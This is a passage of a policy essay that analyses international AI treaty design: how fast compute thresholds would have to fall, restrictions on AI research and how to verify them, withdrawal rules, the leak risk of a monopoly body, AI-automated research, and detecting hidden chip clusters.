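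Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude from this history that non-proliferation is the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent, but they still want governments to reconsider a monopoly because it would need less intrusive inspection. By contrast, Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) argues from Baruch's failure that a single monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement of the kind the IAEA later provided. Kemp doubts that even partial controls can last if they depend on denying technology, and would put more effort into addressing the reasons states want weapons.

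Signore Galilei has the stronger case on whether states would agree to a monopoly, since the only serious attempt to negotiate a nuclear one failed. But partial nuclear controls could tolerate some failures. After Pakistan built a bomb, other countries still had to make their own bomb material, whereas a single published AI model could serve every country outside the treaty that was able to run it.

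## Lowering the compute threshold over time

Governments had decades to adapt nuclear controls to the centrifuge, but an AI treaty would need tightening every year or so. The most direct way to tighten it is to lower the compute threshold, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose. If better methods halve the compute that a dangerous capability requires, halving the threshold keeps that capability out of reach of anyone who obeys the limit.

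### The schedule

Suppose that a threshold of *T* FLOP only just excludes the capability on the day the treaty takes effect. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, the threshold after *t* years must be

*T* / *g*^*t*.

If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the threshold has to fall by a factor of *k* over ln *k* / ln *g* years. The MIRI draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. That limit would have to fall to 10^22 after 4.2 years at a threefold yearly gain, or after two years at a tenfold one. Forethought's threshold of 10^27 would have to fall to 10^24 after 6.3 years at the threefold rate, or three years at the tenfold rate.

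Each time members lower the compute threshold, they have to cut the number of chips allowed in an exempt cluster by the same factor, or exempt clusters will be able to reach the threshold sooner. Sixteen H100s need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP with 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent use. If members cut the threshold tenfold and left the exemption alone, an exempt cluster of that size could break the new limit in ten weeks. After another tenfold cut, it would need one week.

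| Largest exempt cluster | Training limit | Years at 3 times a year | Years at 10 times a year | Owners probably affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 0 | 0 | AI companies, cloud providers, supercomputing centres |
| 8 H100s | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.6 | 0.3 | Start-ups, university departments |
| 1 H100 | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 2.5 | 1.2 | Hospitals and laboratories with a few chips |
| A gaming computer with a tenth of an H100's speed | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | 4.6 | 2.2 | Households |

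The last column is a guess based on price. At 2025 prices, eight H100s cost about $250,000 and one costs about $30,000. Progress may be slower at this scale. If it were 2.2 times a year, the rate Gundlach found for small models with better data, the exemption would shrink to one chip in 3.5 years and to a gaming computer in 6.4.

These times start when the dangerous capability needs only 10^24 FLOP. If it needs 10^26 today, members could keep the limits unchanged for the first 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or the first two at the tenfold rate. A low starting threshold therefore gives members more time, but nobody knows how much. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that scaling laws forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but it is hard to infer from this what the model can do. The laws also assume that methods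 and data stay the same. Because of this uncertainty, MIRI chose a cautious threshold. It expected the agreement to take effect one or two years later, and at the tenfold rate, that delay alone would use up a 10- to 100-fold margin.

### What lower limits would mean for chip owners

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents must keep them in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Governments update their registers of these clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moves a chip. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a large data centre and use them over the internet.

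This would hardly affect a company that already rents its computing power. It would matter more to a university department that keeps two eight-chip servers in its own building, because the rules would cover those servers as soon as the exemption fell below 16 chips. That could happen early. Scher and colleagues say the limit may have to come down to eight. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the draft from If Anyone Builds It, notes that 16 is twice the number that the accompanying book called clearly safe.

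The threshold above which training needs approval would also fall. Scher and colleagues put it at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. After a hundredfold cut it would be 10^20, which a gaming computer could perform in about 12 days. A hospital that wanted to train a model of that size on its own scans would have to submit its code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and then wait for American and Chinese inspectors on the site to approve the training in writing. The draft allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses the treaty's technical body considers safe. As the threshold fell, more ordinary work would depend on such exceptions, and inspectors would have to check that none of them was being used to hide forbidden training.

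The number of sites to monitor would grow quickly. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of the world's AI chips would fill 12,500 clusters of 16, all of which would need monitoring once the exemption fell to a single chip. By comparison, the IAEA monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities. The MIRI draft caps challenge inspections, which investigate suspected violations, at 20 a year in each member state. Moving chips into fewer buildings would help, and Barnett recommends that governments start now by limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead.

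Even so, the inspectors might never catch up. The draft gives members 120 days to find and consolidate their clusters, although its detailed timetable allows up to two years for the smallest. In 120 days, the compute needed for a capability falls by 30 per cent at the threefold rate and by more than half at the tenfold rate. In two years, it falls 9-fold at the slower rate and 100-fold at the faster one. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't monitor clusters of 16 chips reliably even now.

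### Why a single consumer chip is the practical end

Barnett thinks compute-based controls would probably become infeasible once one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The most obvious reason is that there are so many of these cards, and they are in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

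Large training runs are also easier to detect and restrict because many chips have to exchange data. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, giving a group of 128 chips fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The group could still run models for users but couldn't contribute efficiently to a larger training run. If a single chip is enough for the whole run, there are no links to other chips for inspectors to slow down or watch, and the chip uses no more electricity than it would for a video game.

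Governments could instead require locks in the chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that locks able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Factories would then have to produce the new chips, or technicians would have to refit old ones, which Scher and colleagues think might take one or two years if the chips' locations are known. Nobody tracks the locations of gaming cards. At the tenfold rate, the threshold would fall to the level of a gaming computer in 2.2 years, probably before the locks are ready, and cards without locks would remain in use for years.

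A gaming card's small memory might postpone this point. But a treaty at this stage would already cover almost every institution that owns AI chips. Its members would probably lose the political will to continue before they ran out of chips to regulate.

### Who can change the limit

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body's director-general can immediately change the training thresholds or the size of exempt clusters if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree. The earlier version had a council of 15 states, which would vote by simple majority if they couldn't reach consensus within 24 hours. The newer procedure makes it easier for a great power to join, because nobody can outvote it, but it lets either power block a reduction by doing nothing.

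The draft doesn't specify whether the director-general could reissue a change that had lapsed. Members could avoid the problem by writing yearly cuts into the treaty, which would take effect unless the council agreed to stop them. But estimates of yearly progress range from 2-fold to 50-fold, so a fixed schedule would probably be too strict or too slow. The technical body could correct the schedule by testing models trained just below the limit, as the draft already allows. The draft's review conferences, held every three years, would be too infrequent for this, because the compute needed falls 27-fold in three years at the threefold rate and 1,000-fold at the tenfold rate.

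Earlier arms treaties also set numerical limits, such as the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974. That cap could stay the same for decades because a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy. A compute threshold is different because the capability that a FLOP yields keeps rising.

The European Union's AI Act is a closer precedent. Its *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is capable enough to pose a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. The article requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms and hardware. The Commission can do this on its own, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission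 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

France and Germany wanted the EU threshold raised to spare their own companies the extra duties. As more developers train models above a fixed threshold, more of them have a reason to lobby for a higher one. The pressure would be even stronger under a treaty, because its threshold has to fall. The MIRI draft also gives two governments a veto, whereas the EU gives the decision to one institution. The comparison isn't exact, because the EU's threshold only triggers duties and the Commission faces no emergency,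 but it suggests that an assessor shouldn't assume members will make every cut on time.

### What a training threshold misses

Critics doubt that a compute threshold measures the right thing. MIRI accepts three faults, citing Sara Hooker's 2024 paper *On the limitations of compute thresholds as a governance strategy* for each. Better data and methods can outweigh a lack of compute, the effects of compute used after the main training run are poorly understood, and there is no settled way to count operations. MIRI also cites two 2025 papers on the counting problem.

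Lowering the threshold addresses only the first of these faults, and only on average. The definitions in the MIRI draft are meant to deal with the others. They count fine-tuning and reasoning training as training, and they count an operation on 8-bit numbers as a full operation, so that developers can't evade the limit by using simpler arithmetic. But they don't count prompting or other techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged. Scher and colleagues recognise that a new way of prompting could make an old model do much better on an important test. Lowering the training threshold wouldn't prevent this, because it involves no training.

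Long inference is a larger gap, because none of it would count towards the limit. A user can let a reasoning model work for longer, or run many copies and keep the best result. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations. At 50 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s could in theory generate 9 billion tokens a day with it. Limits on memory speed would reduce this considerably, but even a small fraction would be a lot of reasoning.

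Barnett points out that if dangerous results take a great deal of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those. This argument applies less to a group that needs to solve one problem once and can leave an exempt cluster running for months. Lowering the size limit for exempt clusters would help against such a group, even though lowering the training threshold would not. A single H100, for example, has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold a 1-terabyte model, though it can run many smaller ones.

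Defenders of thresholds reply that thresholds need only be a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls them imperfect but among the best available ways to identify potentially high-risk models for closer scrutiny. The treaty proposed in *new ai safety treaty paper out* would use its threshold this way. Crossing it would trigger audits of the model and of the developer's security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause the work if the risk were too high. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) put 98 statements to experts and also consulted the public. Participants generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold with different purposes, but were divided on what role training compute should play.

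The defence is convincing for a threshold that triggers an audit, because a developer whose harmless model exceeds it loses only some time and money. But under a treaty monopoly, everyone except the joint body is also forbidden to train models above the threshold. Dangerous models below it then go unexamined, while harmless models above it are never built. Drafters could reduce both errors by setting the audit threshold well below the ban threshold, as the MIRI draft does. But the two thresholds have to fall together, so audits reach ordinary users long before the ban does.

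### How lower limits reach non-members

A lower threshold takes effect first in the countries that accepted it. Their companies and universities must give up training runs that were legal the year before, while a non-member's developers can ignore the change. Suppose members cut the ban from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP. Using 8-bit numbers, a non-member's 1,000 H100s could still complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, which is 100 times the limit for a member's company. The joint body would still be ahead, but members' own companies might reasonably object to falling behind foreign ones.

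Lower limits therefore affect non-members only if members also deny them chips. Under the MIRI draft, members would by default refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. They would also need permission to sell them any other chip made with a process at least as advanced as 28 nanometres, which dates from the early 2010s. That includes the processors in most modern computers and phones. This rule seems excessive while training a dangerous model takes thousands of AI chips. Once a few gaming cards are enough, members would have to withhold that permission and cut a non-member off from ordinary electronics. Scher and colleagues also mention banning non-members from renting chips and from using AI models over the internet.

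If trade measures fail, the draft allows members to use force against a state suspected of developing superintelligence, whether or not it has joined. They may sabotage computers, seize chips or attack data centres. They are supposed to try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, unless time is short. They must explain each action publicly, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent.

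Force becomes less useful as the threshold falls. A large data centre is a visible target that a state can't easily replace. A forbidden run on 16 chips could take place in any office, and the model might already be elsewhere by the time members found it. The drafters require force to be proportionate, and few governments would support bombing a university for training a model that would have been legal two years earlier.

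### When the threshold cannot fall fast enough

Members may then want to leave the treaty and resume development. Finke (2026) examines this situation in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, using a scenario in which the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training compute. A non-member that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. This would put it roughly level with the leading members, and Finke wants the members to have time to stay ahead.

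Finke bases the notice period for withdrawal on how long the non-member needs to build. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but builders have completed one frontier facility in about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice. That is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

Finke warns that construction could become faster if the smallest restricted training run needs only a small data centre. Lowering the threshold reduces the size of the data centre needed. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 1,000 chips, which fit into an existing building. The further members lower the threshold, the sooner a non-member can train a model at that level, and the less warning members get.

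The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is much stricter about withdrawal. A state must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members may still use force against it after it has left. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a new race, whereas Finke wants members to be able to win one. The stricter rule makes sense for a halt if the danger is that anyone builds superintelligence. But a withdrawing state would have to give up this hardware while a rival outside the treaty is catching up, and the rival's methods may improve tenfold in those 12 months. Some governments would refuse to sign such a clause, and others might break it. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and stayed out despite the sanctions that followed.

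A state might also be able to leave the treaty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks a non-member's realistic chance of overtaking the members could qualify. That would be hard to argue if the treaty contained a schedule for lowering the threshold, because the schedule would show that the drafters had expected others to catch up.

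Members of a monopoly have less reason to withdraw over a non-member's training run, since the joint body can respond with a larger one. But Finke's withdrawal trigger would suit Forethought's plan badly if China stayed out. China could already complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months with a tenth of its chips, so every member could claim the right to leave on the day the treaty took effect. The drafters would have to tie withdrawal to the joint body losing its lead instead.

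## Restricting research so that the threshold can hold

Members would not have to keep lowering the compute threshold if the compute needed for a dangerous capability stopped falling. The MIRI draft therefore restricts not only large training runs but also research into more efficient AI. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months.

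A ban can be useful even if it only slows progress. The table shows how long the largest exempt cluster would take to shrink from 16 H100s to one gaming computer, roughly the point at which controls on compute become impractical. The last column also assumes one discovery as large as the Transformer, which reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years without a large discovery | Years with one |
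|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 3 times | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 times | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| 1.2 times | 27.8 | 17.0 |

If a ban cut yearly progress from threefold to 1.5-fold, members would gain almost eight years. But they would lose more time to a single discovery when ordinary progress is slow. They would lose less than two years at the threefold rate and almost 11 at the slowest rate in the table.

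### What the MIRI draft would restrict

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. First, steady gains in algorithms would eventually make home computers dangerous. Second, sudden jumps could undermine the treaty with little warning, whereas members would have years to see steady gains weakening it. Third, AI might one day be built without deep learning (the training of large neural networks) and need far fewer chips, in which case compute thresholds would offer little protection. Scher and colleagues point out that today's AI learns from much more data than a person does, which suggests that far more efficient methods exist.

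The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would bring it significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- ways to train such AI across sites that inspectors do not watch, or to evade the thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips.

Efficient chips are on the list partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. The treaty's technical body would class each restricted activity as banned or controlled. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and let the technical body review it.

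Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, new materials or climate models, would stay legal as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities. This line is hard to draw, because the Transformer came out of work on machine translation, which looks like a permitted application. An official who approved that project in 2017 would have allowed one of the largest efficiency gains on record. The technical body could redraw the line immediately in an emergency, but only after someone had recognised what a result could be used for.

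Members would also have a duty not to assist banned research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by supplying it with controlled tools or chips. The rule is meant to cover projects that span several countries. If a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have to stop their part of the work.

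The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants this duty to apply abroad, so that a researcher who moved to a non-member state would still risk arrest. The non-member would presumably refuse to hand the researcher over, so the threat would mainly deter people who hoped to go home or travel.

### How inspectors would verify a research ban

Verification would focus on people because satellites can't detect ideas as they can data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI. They counted the people named in the technical reports or announcements of six major models. The counts ranged from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, and the total was about 2,700. They raised the total to 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not publish enough detail.

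The people who matter most may be a much smaller group. In 2025 David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge compute budget. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. A register of 5,000 names would cover most of the people who could lead a large project today but would miss newcomers.

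Verification under the draft would work roughly as follows.

1. Each government sets up an agency that gets to know researchers close to the restricted fields, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. The agency also gives them a secure way to report a forbidden discovery made by accident.
2. American and Chinese officials interview people who used to work on restricted subjects or now work on neighbouring ones.
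3. Officials keep track of where these people work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations such as former AI companies.
4. Whistleblowers can report violations anonymously. Members protect them from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.
5. Inspectors check that permitted training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP use only approved methods. An unfamiliar method is evidence that someone has done restricted research.

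Interviews depend on honest answers, but a researcher might lie, or might say little because the draft allows an official from the home government to be in the room. Barnett adds that researchers could move to states that refuse to cooperate. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified research, and then it cannot reassure its rivals even if it is complying with the treaty.

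Tracking careers and placing auditors should work better against a large project than a small one. Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Members can request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret project, but the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites.

Whistleblowers help only if someone inside the project objects to it. They are least likely to come forward from a military programme whose staff believe they are protecting their country. Members could offer rewards, though Scher and colleagues worry that this would look like paying people to betray their own governments.

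The check on approved methods misses most small experiments, because training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The largest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, at about 10^18 FLOP, would take a single H100 about half an hour. A researcher could test thousands of ideas at that scale without telling anyone. However, methods that save compute only in large runs would look unpromising in such small tests.

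A ban is more likely to slow the spread of ideas than to prevent people from having them. Scher and colleagues suggest restricting funding and publication first, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. That could slow progress considerably, because developers now build on one another's published work. It would do little against a state that already had a good research team.

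### Why a monopoly has more to lose from leaks

The joint body in a treaty monopoly does the research it forbids to others, so its secret methods get further ahead of outsiders' methods every year. Suppose the restrictions hold outsiders' progress to 1.5-fold a year. The next table shows how much less compute outsiders would need if all the joint body's methods leaked at once.

| Years since the treaty began | Saving if the joint body improves 3 times a year | Saving if it improves 10 times a year |
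|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 7-fold |
| 2 | 4-fold | 44-fold |
| 3 | 8-fold | 300-fold |
| 5 | 32-fold | 13,000-fold |

After three years, a leak would equal five years of the outsiders' own progress if the leaked methods had improved at the slower rate, and 14 years if they had improved at the faster one. If a capability needed 10^26 FLOP when the treaty began, outsiders would still need about 3 × 10^25 FLOP three years later using their own methods. With leaked methods that had improved tenfold a year, they would need 10^23 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about five months. The figures in the tenfold column are probably too pessimistic, because that rate includes what latecomers gained by copying the leaders.

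Under a halt, the only secrets that can leak are those that companies held when it began and any that secret projects have added since, so the largest possible leak grows slowly, if at all. Under a monopoly, it keeps growing. If a non-member publishes a stolen method, the computing requirement falls for everyone, including owners of exempt clusters in member states. Members would then have to tighten their limits to match, perhaps within weeks.

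Inspection is also harder under a monopoly than under a halt. Under a halt, inspectors could compare a company's training code with a list of methods already in public use. To recognise a method stolen from the joint body, they would have to know the joint body's secrets, which would make leaks more likely.

A monopoly has some advantages over a halt. It can employ many of the researchers who would otherwise lose their work. MIRI's proposed halt would require paying them to move into safer fields, partly to make it more expensive for a non-member to hire them. The joint body would also probably learn early that a dangerous capability had become cheaper, an advantage the Acheson-Lilienthal plan was meant to provide for nuclear technology. Under a halt, officials would have to judge this without doing the research.

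The joint body could reduce the danger by relying on its larger stock of chips to stay ahead and concentrating on methods that save compute only in very large runs. These methods would be worth little to a small non-member but would still be valuable to China, which could carry out such runs.

### How earlier limits on knowledge fared

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about producing atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone discovered it, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. This "born secret" rule covers private researchers as well as government staff. Scher and colleagues note that the courts have never settled whether it is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case as moot after a newspaper printed similar material.

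Secrecy did not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union or centrifuge designs from Pakistan, but it probably delayed countries without spies by a few years. Any country still had to build the plants.

Cryptography, the mathematics of codes, was harder to contain because anyone with a computer could use a published method. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency, which intercepts and decodes messages for the US government, warned an engineering society that publishing papers on cryptography might break export law, but researchers published them anyway. Until 1996, the government treated encryption as a military product under its arms-export rules. It also placed secrecy orders on hundreds of cryptography patents over the decades. These controls held back private companies, but in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad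 over the internet. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years and brought no charges.

AI methods fall between these two cases. They can spread as easily as a cryptography paper, but using them to train a frontier model still takes a lot of chips. Secrecy should therefore work better for AI than it did for cryptography, as long as chips remain scarce.

Scientists sometimes accept limits without a law. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out some dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Paying scientists can also help. From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful research, so that they would not sell their skills to states that wanted a bomb.

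### The cryptography pause of 2026

In 2026 the US government again tried to slow research on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that both companies had paused such work at the NSA's request. A few days later, a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had paused too. VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

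The NSA is considering stricter rules, including security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' results. Rivals could also try to steal a joint body's results.

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But they did not mention a pause, and they warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

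*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust codes that have survived attempts to break them, and nobody can assume that mathematical results will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject as a co-founder of a company that sells encryption products. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

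Testing codes helps defenders because they can replace the ones researchers find to be weak, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027. Defenders have no comparable repair to make when researchers find a cheaper way to train AI. The argument about borders does apply to AI, and it is strongest against a ban by one country. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A treaty that included China would remove much of this objection, but Forethought's plan without China would not.

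The pause also shows that a government can get a few large companies to stop a line of research within weeks, but not that anyone could verify a similar pause abroad.

### When AI does the research

Most of the checks in the MIRI draft assume that people do the research, but AI increasingly does part of it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

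EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help.

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

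AI is also getting better at deciding which experiments are worth doing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

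That would be especially useful to a non-member with few chips. In an earlier example, a state with 1,000 H100s spent nine tenths of its compute on experiments and had a tenth left for its final training run. If it could get the same results with 2.3 times less experimental compute, it would have about 60 per cent left for that run. At a threefold yearly gain, this sixfold increase would bring the final run forward by about 1.6 years. The real benefit could be smaller, since eight test tasks may not represent a whole research programme.

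A register of 5,000 researchers is much less useful if a few unregistered people can direct thousands of AI agents. Their project would have fewer employees to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Barnett concludes that restrictions on human researchers would become far less effective, and warns that developers have strong incentives to build AI that automates research because its dangers are less obvious.

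Inspectors would then have to monitor inference too, which Scher and colleagues call much harder than checking for forbidden training. In August 2025 they thought existing AI was not obviously good enough at research for this to matter much. That view is harder to defend after the results of 2026.

The shortage of chips would still slow an automated project. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up daily bills of $23,000 for coding agents. A small non-member could not afford many researchers who used agents that heavily, but the joint body could. Automation would therefore widen the gap between the joint body's methods and everyone else's, and make a leak of those methods more valuable.

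### Scientific freedom and lost benefits

Restrictions on AI research would limit what scientists may study, publish and teach. They could also give governments a pretext to watch people they dislike, since officials would keep lists of researchers and question them about their work. Some people might lose access to their own results. According to one of Reuters' sources, the NSA's rules could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and bar them from seeing it.

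Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defend it here as the only way to stop better methods from undoing the limits on training. To prevent abuse, they propose narrow rules, shared control by several countries and public reporting. They also argue that an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people.

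That comparison fits a halt better than a monopoly. A halt is meant to prevent anyone from having such a system, while a monopoly would give one organisation the best AI and the sole right to improve it. The organisation's members would need strong checks on it, and outside scientists could not replicate its work or easily find its mistakes.

The ban would also deprive people of some benefits of cheaper AI. A hospital might have to keep using an expensive model when a better method could have cut its costs tenfold, and a ban on more efficient chips would mean higher electricity bills. Scher and colleagues expect little harm outside AI because research on applications could continue. But many applications improve because the general models they use improve, so exempting research on applications would preserve only part of the benefit.

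A joint body could make up for more of this loss than a halt could, by running its best models for hospitals and laboratories without publishing how it trained them. It would still have to limit access to the models to prevent distillation.

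## Using the monopoly's own AI to police rivals

Lower thresholds and research bans are meant to keep outsiders below the dangerous level. Under a monopoly, unlike a halt, the joint body can also keep improving its own AI. It could use that AI to find hidden projects, inspect chips more cheaply, and repair weaknesses before rivals with weaker AI exploit them. At the extreme, it could disable a rival's project.

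For this to work, the joint body must be far ahead in the skills that policing requires, which is not the same as having the most compute. It must gain that lead before any non-member crosses the danger level. The governments in charge must also be able to trust the AI, since they would act on its findings against other states.

### The singleton and the vulnerable world

An earlier version of this idea appears in Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which used "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. One could arise if somebody gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to stop everyone else from catching up. A joint body would be a limited singleton,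 supreme only in advanced AI, but it would need much the same power over rivals.

Bostrom's later essay *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gives a reason for wanting such power. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom argues that the world is exposed because states can't reliably stop small groups from doing something highly illegal, and nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.

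AI would help close the first gap. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and human officers review anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's income. Bostrom does not recommend the scheme or judge whether its benefits outweigh its dangers overall. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

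A treaty monopoly is meant to close the second gap. It would also have to close the first if a few chips became enough to train a dangerous model.

### Finding hidden projects

Large data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how quickly this clue disappears as clusters shrink.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
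|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rarely on buildings this small |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A program that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Small sites are also harder to find in electricity records. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a cluster of 100 chips.

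Better AI can't extract a clue that isn't in the picture. It could, however, combine weak clues from images, electricity bills, sales records and job advertisements, and so reduce false alarms. Suppose that *n* of *N* buildings hide a cluster, and that a system detects a share *s* of these and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest. The share of flagged buildings that really hide a cluster is

*sn* / (*sn* + *f*(*N* − *n*)).

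If ten secret clusters were hidden among a million similar buildings, a system that detected 90 per cent of the clusters and wrongly flagged one building in 100 would produce about 10,000 false alarms and nine real finds. If it wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, nearly half of its 19 alarms would be real, and inspecting all 19 would fit within the 20 challenge inspections a year that the MIRI draft allows in each member state. Nobody knows whether such accuracy is possible. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether combined methods could find small clusters or whether such clusters are undetectable in principle.

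Deliberate concealment makes the task harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out with full confidence, although the largest would be hard to hide. They base their 10,000-chip limit on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

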